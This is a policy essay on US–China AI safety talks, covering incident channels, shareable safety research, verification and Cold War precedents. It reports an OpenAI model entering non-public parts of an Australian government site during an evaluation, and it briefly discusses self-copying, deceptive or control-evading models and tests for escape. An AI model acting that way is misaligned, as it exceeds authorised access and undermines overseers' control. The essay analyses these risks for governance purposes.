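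The CICIR essay is the most ambitious and the least practical. It warns that loss of control over AI could spread into nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards an effective framework. An institute with ties to the security services would be unlikely to have published this if its superiors considered loss of control a foreign fantasy. But a joint leading role would also raise China to America's rank, so the argument serves China's interests too.

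The two sides agree most on non-state actors, exchanging test methods and warning each other. They disagree about who else should take part and whether to discuss chips. Abiri argues that the incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so he would have the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### One alert, step by step

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would have to handle this kind of incident if, for example, the same thing happened to a hospital network in Shanghai.

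| Step | What has to happen | What the governments have said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | The American company notices and tells Washington | Nothing about what companies must report |
| 2. Threshold | Washington decides whether the incident is serious enough | That the channel is for "serious" incidents |
| 3. Contact | An American official reaches the right person in China | That the line will be direct, but not who will staff it |
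| 4. Content | The message explains what happened | Nothing |
| 5. Judgement | Beijing decides whether it was an accident | Nothing |
| 6. Response | The two sides contain the damage | Nothing |

The first step depends on the company, because the government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Bessent said in May that the leading developers' cooperation with Washington had been entirely voluntary. A company that has just broken into a foreign hospital has lawyers and shareholders to consider, and it may want to finish its own investigation before telling the government.

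Washington then has to decide whether this is a serious incident. Before the September summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, and viewing some hospital files might not qualify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the line. A high threshold would keep the line free for emergencies but leave officials with no practice in using it, while a low one would give them that practice but might lead them to ignore the messages.

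A call from an official in Washington at 3 p.m. on a Friday in June would reach Beijing at 3 a.m. on Saturday. Someone awake there must be able to understand a technical report and have the authority to wake a minister. So far the Chinese foreign ministry has declined even to name the department in charge.

The hardest part is deciding what to say in the message. The hospital needs to know which machines the agent entered, how it got in, and whether it is still running. But explaining how it got in may reveal a software flaw that American intelligence agencies would like to keep secret, or that Chinese ones could use elsewhere. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay sharing even that.

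Beijing must then decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had hacked the hospital on purpose could send the same apology. The message is more credible if it reaches the Chinese before they notice the break-in and includes details of where to look, since a spy would have no reason to give away an operation that was still secret. A late or vague warning would look like an excuse. Without any warning, Chinese investigators who traced the intrusion to American servers would probably assume it was an attack. Xiao has raised this danger, and so has Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where he argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

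The governments would have to agree on how to respond to a notification: whether the sender must shut the model down, whether the receiver may question the company, and whether the receiver will refrain from retaliating during talks. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise about nuclear accidents. Their 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. An AI channel would need a similar list of events, but it would be harder to write because a misbehaving agent is harder to recognise than a detonation.

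A harder case would be someone in a third country modifying a Chinese open-weight model and using it to attack an American power company. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. But the Chinese developer can't see how a downloaded copy is used, so Beijing would have nothing to report. The Americans would know first, and they would be calling to ask for help rather than to give a warning. The published texts don't cover this case, although it best fits Washington's worry about non-state actors.

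### Why agreements stop at the channel

A communication channel is one of the easiest things for two rival leaders to announce, because it needs no new law, limits no company and can begin as a telephone number. Officials with less authority than the leaders, and less reason to hurry, have to make the difficult decisions later.

Asia Society's criticism is that neither government has a body with both expertise and authority, and it applies to almost every step of the alert. In China the foreign ministry can agree to a dialogue, but it cannot tell the CAC which incidents to report or make Alibaba share its test results. The CAC and the industry ministry have more expertise, but they don't run relations with Washington. Each agency can wait for another to act, and a cautious official has good reason to, because giving the Americans information about a Chinese model could look like a leak.

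The choice of negotiators adds to the problem. Asia Society singled out Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as the Politburo members who matter most for AI, but He Lifeng, who handles trade, met Bessent in New York. Bessent is a finance official. The two men know each other, meet regularly and have their presidents' confidence, but relying on them also ties AI safety to the trade dispute. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and in September they extended it by only two months. If it collapses, the AI talks could easily collapse too. China has broken off contact at bad moments before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

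Progress on trade shows that the two bureaucracies can follow through when they want to. The presidents agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and by the September summit it had started work, with $30 billion of goods in each direction marked for tariff cuts. The AI dialogue dates from the same May summit but had no published agenda six months later. Farmers and manufacturers on both sides were waiting for the tariff cuts, and ministries could count the results, whereas leaving an alert system unstaffed causes nobody an immediate financial loss.

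Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the stability "more durable and institutionalized". A first exercise, or even the name of the responsible Chinese department, would be good evidence for his view.

### The American case for talking

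Americans can support the talks without trusting Beijing. The Biden officials who negotiated in Geneva described open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition". Bessent, who serves a very different president, makes much the same argument. He told an audience in New York that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, and that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

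The argument for talks is based on American self-interest. If a Chinese company learns that one of its agents has got loose in American networks, the United States is better off hearing about it that day. It is also better off if Beijing doesn't mistake an American agent loose in China for an attack. The two countries don't have to like each other to get these benefits, and the September agreement didn't require Washington to give up any chips or models in return. Even McGuire, who wants to put pressure on China first, would let talks on safety continue.

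The main risk for Washington is relying on a communication line that doesn't work. An American official who expects a warning from Beijing may take silence to mean that nothing has happened, when the Chinese developer never told its government or the message is sitting with the wrong ministry. The two sides could reduce this risk with little effort by sending each other test messages at unannounced times and recording how long someone with authority takes to reply.

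## What safety knowledge could rivals share without helping each other compete?

Many techniques that make an AI system safer also make it more useful, so an American laboratory that explains one to a Chinese laboratory may be helping a competitor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful text, but also better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

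In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two ways a conversation about safety can do damage. Participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced their country's systems already are. A careless remark can reveal this without any technical detail. If a developer mentions that it has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its newest model could have that ability.

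A country can want safety talks for the information its rival reveals in them. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have a reason to say little in such talks, since they can read this too.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rough test that if a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can calculate those percentages, just as nobody can plot Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line. A 2 per cent gain in hacking would also matter more than a 2 per cent gain in writing poetry. An easier test is to ask what the rival would learn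 that it couldn't get from published papers or work out for itself.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both countries gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Unlike these devices, which don't make a bomb more powerful, some AI safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also make a chatbot better.

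Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask four questions about any joint research. Would it advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere? Would it help the rival more than oneself? Would it expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers need to describe in order to study AI cyberattacks? And could a partner use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They then grade four kinds of work:

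| Kind of work | Advances AI abilities | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking whether a claim about an AI system is true | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
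| Evaluations: tests of abilities and safety | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable, but they don't advise against the other two. The grades are the judgement of researchers who mostly favour cooperation, and they cover only the risks. Protocols get good grades largely because they contain what everyone already knows. A shared protocol could therefore satisfy all four questions without making anyone safer, while a riskier exchange about evaluations might prevent a disaster.

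Protocols also pose a political risk, because governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese influence over telecommunications standards as an example, but add that such misuse is the exception.

### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

A topic that is safe to discuss can still fail if the two sides don't both care about it. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in the two countries' policy and company documents, and set aside topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. In a later paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) drew 430 quotations from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and graded the overlap on each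 topic as strong, moderate or weak.

They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, the wish to involve many kinds of organisation in governing AI, and using AI to improve safety. The two sides also had common ground on preventing the theft of model weights. They differed more in how they treated biological and chemical misuse.

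These results are now dated. The American half of the comparison relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day the original report came out. In China, TC260 has since issued two new versions of its framework, and CAICT has added "misuse in dangerous domains" to its safety benchmark. The gap on biological misuse has probably narrowed.

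A small 2026 poll supports this. Before the September summit, Kimmel, a former diplomat, asked 13 experts for *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* to rate 12 topics by their value and by the chance that official talks could make progress on them. Weapons threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk scored highest overall. But the seven former American officials thought talks had a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety were more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel recruited most of the 13 through personal contacts, so the ranking is only suggestive. The officials' pessimism deserves some weight because they had negotiated with China.

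### Shared terms and thresholds

Rivals could agree on common definitions without giving up much, and this would make warnings easier to understand. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin said that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had risen from "low" to "medium", according to Concordia AI. An American listener can't tell whether that matches an American developer's "medium". If both countries defined the levels by what a model can help an untrained person do, the warning would mean the same in both. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary was a start, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists it among the results of research cooperation that grew even as policy cooperation broke down.

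Rivals reveal very little by sharing a definition, although insisting on a threshold for one danger may suggest that they have already seen it. A bigger problem, as Kimmel warns, is that the two sides can appear to agree on words such as "safety" and "controllability" while interpreting them differently. A definition based on a test result leaves less room for this than one based on adjectives. The incident channel needs a test-based definition too.

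Analysts disagree about whether thresholds should also commit anyone to act. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this is unrealistic until regular contact has built some trust, and want the experts to exchange methods without negotiating. Their approach is easier to begin, but it would let either government learn that a model has crossed a threshold and do nothing.

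### Evaluation methods

If Chinese and American testers used similar methods, they could interpret each other's results and wouldn't have to repeat all the work. Zhou Bowen has proposed that countries explore recognizing each other's evaluation results. *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) argues that red-team testing and joint research don't require the two countries to have the same laws.

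Sharing safety tests can help a rival compete because it can reveal elicitation techniques, which testers use to find out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks and which developers later built into products. A tester who explains how to get a model's best performance on a hacking test also explains how to make it hack better. Even a test that doesn't use these techniques gives a developer who wants the dangerous ability a way to measure progress towards it.

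Guest and Williams would therefore be reluctant to share methods of testing for offensive abilities, such as knowledge about weapons. They would be more willing to share tests for evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control, because it is hard to see how China could attack the United States with a model that escapes from China. But methods for testing whether a model can work independently may help a company build better agents.

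Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the United States and China start by sharing how to organise a red team. Neither side would explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants American developers to help decide what the US government can safely say. They know best what would reveal a trade secret, but they also have an interest in calling a great deal secret.

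Rivals have already shared some safety knowledge without negotiating. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses Inspect, software that Britain published. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, reports that the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the 18 models it tested.

This supports the common argument that leaks aren't a worry because published research is available to everyone anyway. Guest and Williams agree that discussing published research adds little risk. But they think discussions would be more productive if participants could describe what they have seen in unreleased systems, where the secrets are. Talking about published work still has some value, because a researcher who has tried ten published methods can say which two worked.

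Another worry is that the United States would share knowledge and get none back. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity a condition of cooperation, and would have the two countries share methods for detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, although he doesn't want them to copy its controls on speech. He also expects some future advances in safety testing to come from China.

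### Alignment research

Alignment methods would do the most good if they worked, because they could prevent an accident instead of measuring the danger. They also include some of the leakiest knowledge, such as better ways of using human feedback. Guest and Williams suggest three subjects with less commercial value:

- Multi-agent safety, which aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact with each other. Simple trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" on American stock markets in 2010. Chinese and American agents will meet on the same networks, so neither country can solve this problem alone.
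- Power aversion, which aims to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that it doesn't need for its task.
- Anomaly detection, which spots when a system is behaving strangely or has received an input very unlike its training data.

Making an AI system power-averse may also make it less capable, so the method is safe to share, but a competitor has little reason to use it. The easiest techniques to share may therefore be the ones that companies are least likely to adopt unless a regulator requires them to.

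Filters against misuse can block political speech as well as dangerous instructions. Guest and Williams advise considering what a partner would use a filter for before explaining how to build a better one.

Safeguards for open-weight models may be the best subject from an American point of view. Anyone in the United States can download a Chinese model, so Americans benefit directly if Chinese developers learn to build safeguards that users can't remove. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that both countries have a growing interest in overseeing the most capable open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander also favour joint technical work, but warn Washington not to use that work to push China away from open release. Beijing would take that as an attempt to hold its companies back, and the US government itself encourages open models.

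### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Both countries would be safer if criminals couldn't steal weights from either, and Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison suggests that both recognise the danger. Bucknall and colleagues propose common standards for secure storage and ways for an outsider to check that a company meets them without seeing the weights. Countries have similarly worked on international standards for cryptography while keeping their own systems confidential.

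But each government also suspects the other of stealing model weights. Describing how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them, and Guest and Williams would keep such details off the agenda. The two sides could discuss what good security should achieve, for example that no single employee can copy the weights, but not how a particular company achieves it. Sharing this knowledge also has limited benefit in China for now, because its developers publish the weights of so many of their best models. The benefit will grow if more of them follow Alibaba in keeping a stronger version closed.

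### Ways to verify an agreement

Verification research studies how to check a claim without learning much else. Finding out what data a company used to train its model takes an open-ended investigation. But if the company hands over a dataset and says "we trained on this", an inspector only has to confirm or refute that statement. Other methods might check how much computing power a training run used.

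The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, shows how to limit what an inspector sees. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so a country knows what the visitors' cameras can pick up. Inspections of AI facilities would need similar limits, because a person who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its physical security, and a device that monitors chips may require detailed knowledge of how they work.

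The special danger of joint development is that a partner could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make cheating harder but not impossible.

The methods are also immature. Mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification don't yet work for large language models, and any device that monitors chips has to withstand tampering by the chips' owner. Kimmel doubts that China would accept the transparency involved, and compares China's position in AI to its pursuit of nuclear parity before negotiating limits.

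Research on verification may be worth doing now, even though there is no AI agreement to verify yet. If the American and Chinese governments ever want to limit AI quickly, they will need methods that both already trust. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on measuring nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped arms control agreements to progress.

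### An example: comparable tests for biological misuse

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each want to know whether a model would help an untrained person to misuse biology. They don't want to exchange dangerous knowledge, only to ensure that "high risk" in one country's report means roughly the same in the other's. They could divide the information like this:

| Part of the test | What each could disclose | What each would hold back |
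|---|---|---|
| Categories | Broad areas, such as general biology, help with ordinary laboratory work, and refusal of harmful requests | The specific hazards it tests for |
| Procedure | How many people take part, how long they have, what help the comparison group gets, and how graders work | Questions, answer keys, and prompts that got past safeguards |
| Threshold | How much extra help counts as serious, and how certain the result must be | Secret intelligence about who might attempt an attack |
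| Results | Scores for models that anyone can use | Scores for unreleased models |

Each institute recruits 200 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless stand-in task. Half can use the model, and the rest can only search the internet. The institutes agree that an improvement of 20 percentage points is serious. In the American test, 30 per cent of the internet-only group and 48 per cent of the model's users succeed, an improvement of 18 points. In the Chinese test, the figures are 20 and 45 per cent, an improvement of 25 points.

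The American institute would call the model acceptable and the Chinese one would call it dangerous, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, each result has a margin of error of about 13 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, an institute would need 600 to 700 people per group. Two institutes with matching procedures could reach that number sooner by combining their results, which gives them a reason to cooperate even if they don't trust each other.

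The two institutes still need to know whether their secret questions are equally hard. They could find out without showing each other the questions if each ran its own test on the same five open-weight models, which both can download, and published the scores. If one institute consistently scores the models as much safer than the other does, its questions are probably too easy. For this to work, CAICT would have to start naming the models it tests.

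Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for developers to game shared tests. A company that has seen the questions can train its model to refuse exactly those without reducing the underlying danger. But secrecy could also let an institute test foreign models honestly and go easy on domestic ones. The other institute could catch this by retesting a model with public weights, but not a closed model it had no access to.

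Bucknall and colleagues would call this arrangement coordination, because each institute works separately towards a common goal. American and British institutes have gone further and tested an OpenAI model together before its release. Joint testing with a rival would mean giving it privileged access to the model and the testing systems, which creates more opportunities for harm. A possible compromise is a secure computing environment in which the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't read the test questions, though such systems are still at an early stage.

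Export-control law could stop even the modest version. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers must already check their partners against sanctions lists and their subject against the Commerce Control List, the American list of restricted goods and technologies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is blacklisted, so an American institute would find it particularly difficult to work with. Access to the model itself can also be restricted. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington still limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users in mid-July 2026.

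The institutes could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing their categories, procedures and thresholds instead of sending them to each other. American export rules generally exempt published information, and China's draft controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public through academic papers. Lawyers would still need to review each document before publication. If they objected to the technical details, Sheehan's fallback is for the two sides to discuss their general approach to testing, which would at least show each side whether the other had thought seriously about the problem.

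## Can contact between researchers change what governments and companies do?

Contact between researchers can influence governments, but there is little proof that it has done so for AI. The best precedent comes from the Cold War, when American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous and both governments later agreed to limit them. Historians still argue about how much the scientists influenced that agreement. In AI, some ideas from joint meetings have later appeared in Chinese documents, but they usually had at least one other plausible source.

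A conversation at a meeting could lead to a decision in several ways:

- Advice: a scientist learns of a risk abroad and warns leaders at home.
- Wording: a joint statement contains a proposal that officials later adopt.
- Personal ties: people who know each other pass messages in a crisis.
- Practice: engineers take a test or a safety rule back to their company.
- Better information about the rival: each side learns that the other is worried too, which weakens the argument that the rival will race ahead whatever anyone else does.

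### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, with funding from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. They brought together American and Soviet scientists who had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons together. By 1964 the Americans were trying to persuade their Soviet colleagues to oppose anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Moscow was already building an ABM system. PIR Center (2024), a Russian think tank, sums up the Soviet view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

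The Americans argued that defences could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and defences that can stop 200. If one side strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's warheads, its defences can stop the 150 left to fire back. Without defences, those 150 would get through, and fear of them would discourage the attack. Defences therefore give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. They also speed up the arms race, because the cheapest way to counter a rival's defences is to build more warheads.

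Some Soviet scientists changed their views. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study that relies heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Informal meetings in between seem to have persuaded him. A smaller Soviet–American study group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, also continued the discussions between conferences.

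Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, names two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who helped persuade their government to limit missile defences. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites.

In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) gives the scientists the most credit, saying the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits a wider group of American experts, whose ideas first became US government policy and then spread to the Soviet Union. People who took part in the negotiations also credited Pugwash, according to the *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

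Millionshchikov went further in a 1972 draft memorandum to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, listing six treaties that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, as Evangelista (2023) recounts in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. But he was reporting on his own movement's achievements, so he had reason to overstate them.

### What historians dispute

The evidence is weakest on whether the Soviet scientists influenced their leaders. Rani finds strong evidence that the scientists changed their own minds but only weak evidence that they changed the government's, partly because few records of their advice survive. Soviet leaders may have decided for themselves that missile defence didn't work. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) cites a CIA memorandum from August 1970, which concluded that Moscow had scaled back its system, probably because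 it recognised that a determined attack could defeat it. If so, the Soviets gave up little by signing the treaty. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as the scientists' warnings having been crucial.

American politics provides another explanation. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding the first part of a 12-site defensive system, and the vice president broke the tie. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Pentagon's leaders then backed strict limits because they expected Congress to pay for only two sites and wanted to hold the Soviets to the same number. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, they asked for four American sites for every Soviet one, so they had evidently not adopted the scientists' view of stability.

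Grynaviski (2014), in *Constructive Illusions*, argues that the American and Soviet governments reached the ABM treaty because they misunderstood each other. In May 1971 they announced that they would negotiate limits on missile defences "together with" limits on offensive weapons. The Americans took this to mean that both would be negotiated at the same time. The Soviet negotiator, whose text used a weaker Russian word, took it to mean that the ABM treaty would come first. Each side could support the announcement under its own reading. Grynaviski thinks the superpowers would never have cooperated if each had understood what the other wanted.

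This seriously challenges the hope that better information leads to cooperation. An American who learns more about China's AI plans might conclude that Beijing really is racing. But ambiguity suits some agreements better than others. Two governments can count missile sites even if they have different reasons for limiting them. A channel for communicating about incidents, however, will fail the first time it is needed if they disagree about what an incident is.

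Cost, technical failure and the wish for a treaty already gave Soviet leaders reasons to accept a limit, and the most plausible reading is that the scientists made them more willing to do so. This fits Kubbig's conditions for success, since the scientists raised the right subject at the right moment, kept lasting networks and looked for common interests.

There is less evidence that personal ties help in a crisis. British Pugwash (2025) says that its scientists' contacts gave the US and Soviet governments an unofficial channel during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This is the organisation's own account, and the contacts may not have changed any decisions. There is no publicly known comparable episode involving AI.

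Pugwash is also famous because it seems to have worked, so it is weak evidence about the average dialogue. A historian of arms control made this objection to Rani, who replied that the case shows how much a rare success can achieve. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. The effort might be worthwhile even if only one of them succeeds, but nobody can tell in advance which one will, or whether any will.

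### Where the comparison with AI fails

Missile defence was expensive and possibly useless, so the American and Soviet governments could give it up without losing much, but governments today expect AI to make them richer and stronger. The American and Soviet governments also owned the missiles, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and can lobby against limits.

Meetings were more valuable when scientists had few other ways to exchange ideas. Chinese researchers read Western papers and essays as soon as they appear, and Evangelista notes that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are much more extensive than Soviet–American contacts were. A Chinese scientist who attends a dialogue may therefore learn little that isn't already online. Private conversation can still help, because scientists can ask an author whether he or she really believes what the paper says.

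The Soviet Union and the United States were roughly equal in nuclear weapons by the time they negotiated limits on them. China trails the United States in computing power, and its leaders may not want limits on AI until they have caught up.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that Washington had already proposed a limit on missile defences. President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to avoid the expense of an arms race. A Soviet scientist who was persuaded could therefore urge Moscow to accept the American offer. In 2025 a Chinese scientist who feared loss of control had no American offer to recommend, because the Trump administration was dismissing AI safety. The talks agreed in 2026 have partly changed that.

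In both periods, unrelated quarrels could end cooperation. China suspended its climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

### How advice reaches Chinese leaders

Soviet leaders respected scientists enough to give them privileged access. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the same. Chinese experts can reach policymakers in several ways. They lecture the Politburo at its study sessions, sit on ministry committees that draft principles and standards, and work for state think tanks such as CAICT. Universities and think tanks also send leaders short confidential reports, known as *neican* (内参, "internal reference"), and a leader who likes one may write an instruction on it. These reports may be the most important route, but their influence is hard to trace because outsiders rarely see them.

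Many participants in the AI dialogues have at least one such route:

| Participant | Contact with foreign researchers | Route to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Co-founded IDAIS | Personal standing, including a public letter of praise from Xi |
| Xue Lan | Signed IDAIS statements | Adviser to the State Council; chaired the science ministry's AI committee |
| Fu Ying | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Former vice foreign minister |
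| Zeng Yi | Co-led a 2025 report with a Cambridge scholar | Member of the science ministry's committee |
| Zhou Bowen | Attended IDAIS in Shanghai | Chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | Signed the IDAIS Shanghai statement | Work at CAICT, under the industry ministry |
| Gao Wen | Spoke at Concordia AI's forum | Lectured the Politburo in 2018; sits on a national advisory committee |

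Zhou's post may now be the most useful, because the CAC relies on TC260's standards when it approves models, and the science ministry has lost influence over AI. But researchers with access to officials may not urge caution. Gao, for example, has recently insisted on development.

A professor who strayed far from national goals would probably lose the access that makes their advice valuable. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow those goals.

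Chinese officials may still be open to persuasion. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026), Matt Sheehan says he asked people involved in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework about its new passages on misuse and loss of control. They told him that these issues were on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about them. Advisers have the best chance of persuading officials who have noticed a problem but not settled on an answer.

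Regular contact probably helps too. Rani suspects that dialogues are less promising when participants meet rarely and have no chance to build trust. Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of dialogue since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The IDAIS scientists have met five times.

### Did the scientists' words reach official texts?

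Several ideas in the IDAIS statements resemble later Chinese texts, but most of them have another likely origin:

| Idea | Joint statement | Chinese text | Another likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that copies itself and seeks power | Beijing, March 2024 | TC260's first framework, September 2024 | Older Western writing on superintelligence |
| Early warning and emergency plans | Venice, September 2024 | Politburo study session, April 2025 | China's 2017 AI plan, which already asked for early warnings |
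| Models already undermining human control | Shanghai, July 2025 | TC260's third framework, September 2026 | The industry reports that the framework cites |
| AI safety as a "global public good" | Venice, September 2024 | A paper by Chinese institutions, July 2024 | The Chinese paper came first |

The last row suggests that ideas travel in both directions. Xue Lan led the drafting of the Chinese paper, which came out two months before the scientists used nearly the same phrase in the title of their Venice statement.

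The link to the Politburo looks strongest at first. In Venice, the scientists asked for early-warning thresholds. Five months later, CnAISDA, several of whose leaders had signed IDAIS statements, made the same request in English. In April 2025 the Politburo called for early warning and emergency response, which Singer and colleagues saw as a possible sign of influence.

But in the Chinese version of its text, CnAISDA calls only for early warning (预警) and does not mention "thresholds". The version that Chinese officials were most likely to read therefore lacked the distinctive part of the scientists' proposal. The remaining wording is a standard phrase in Chinese emergency management, and Xi used much the same phrase at WAIC in July 2026, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS.

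Standard phrases are weak evidence that the scientists influenced officials. Suppose officials who had taken an idea from the scientists would write "early warning" 90 per cent of the time, and officials who had never heard of them would write it 80 per cent of the time. Finding the phrase would then multiply the odds of influence by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A ban on any AI system copying itself without explicit human approval, which the scientists proposed in Beijing, would be stronger evidence. If the chance of such a ban appearing in a Chinese regulation were 30 per cent with their influence and 3 per cent without it, finding the ban would multiply the odds by ten.

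Good evidence of influence would therefore combine unusual wording with a person who was at both the meeting and the drafting. A record of an earlier draft without the idea, or an official's account of where the idea came from, would be even better. No published evidence about the Politburo's request meets this standard.

CAICT is a somewhat better example. Two of its employees signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, and seven months later CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. The connection is direct, and the change affects actual tests. But foreign developers had published many experiments on deceptive models by then, so CAICT's staff could have made the same decision without attending the meeting.

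### Effects on official talks and on companies

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles a proposal made that May by Xiao Qian, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Track 2 dialogues can contribute in this way because officials in a hurry tend to pick up existing proposals. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government lack time for "100-hour dialogues" and depend on outside experts for ideas. But the idea for the channel may have come from elsewhere, since hotlines are among the oldest tools of diplomacy and Washington had proposed its own alert system.

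Official pressure and new technology explain at least as much as contact between researchers does. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the subject "the cold shoulder" and accepted it after realising that talks had little downside. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed the Trump administration's mind. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons isn't clear evidence of influence either. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had already decided, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control, and that the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

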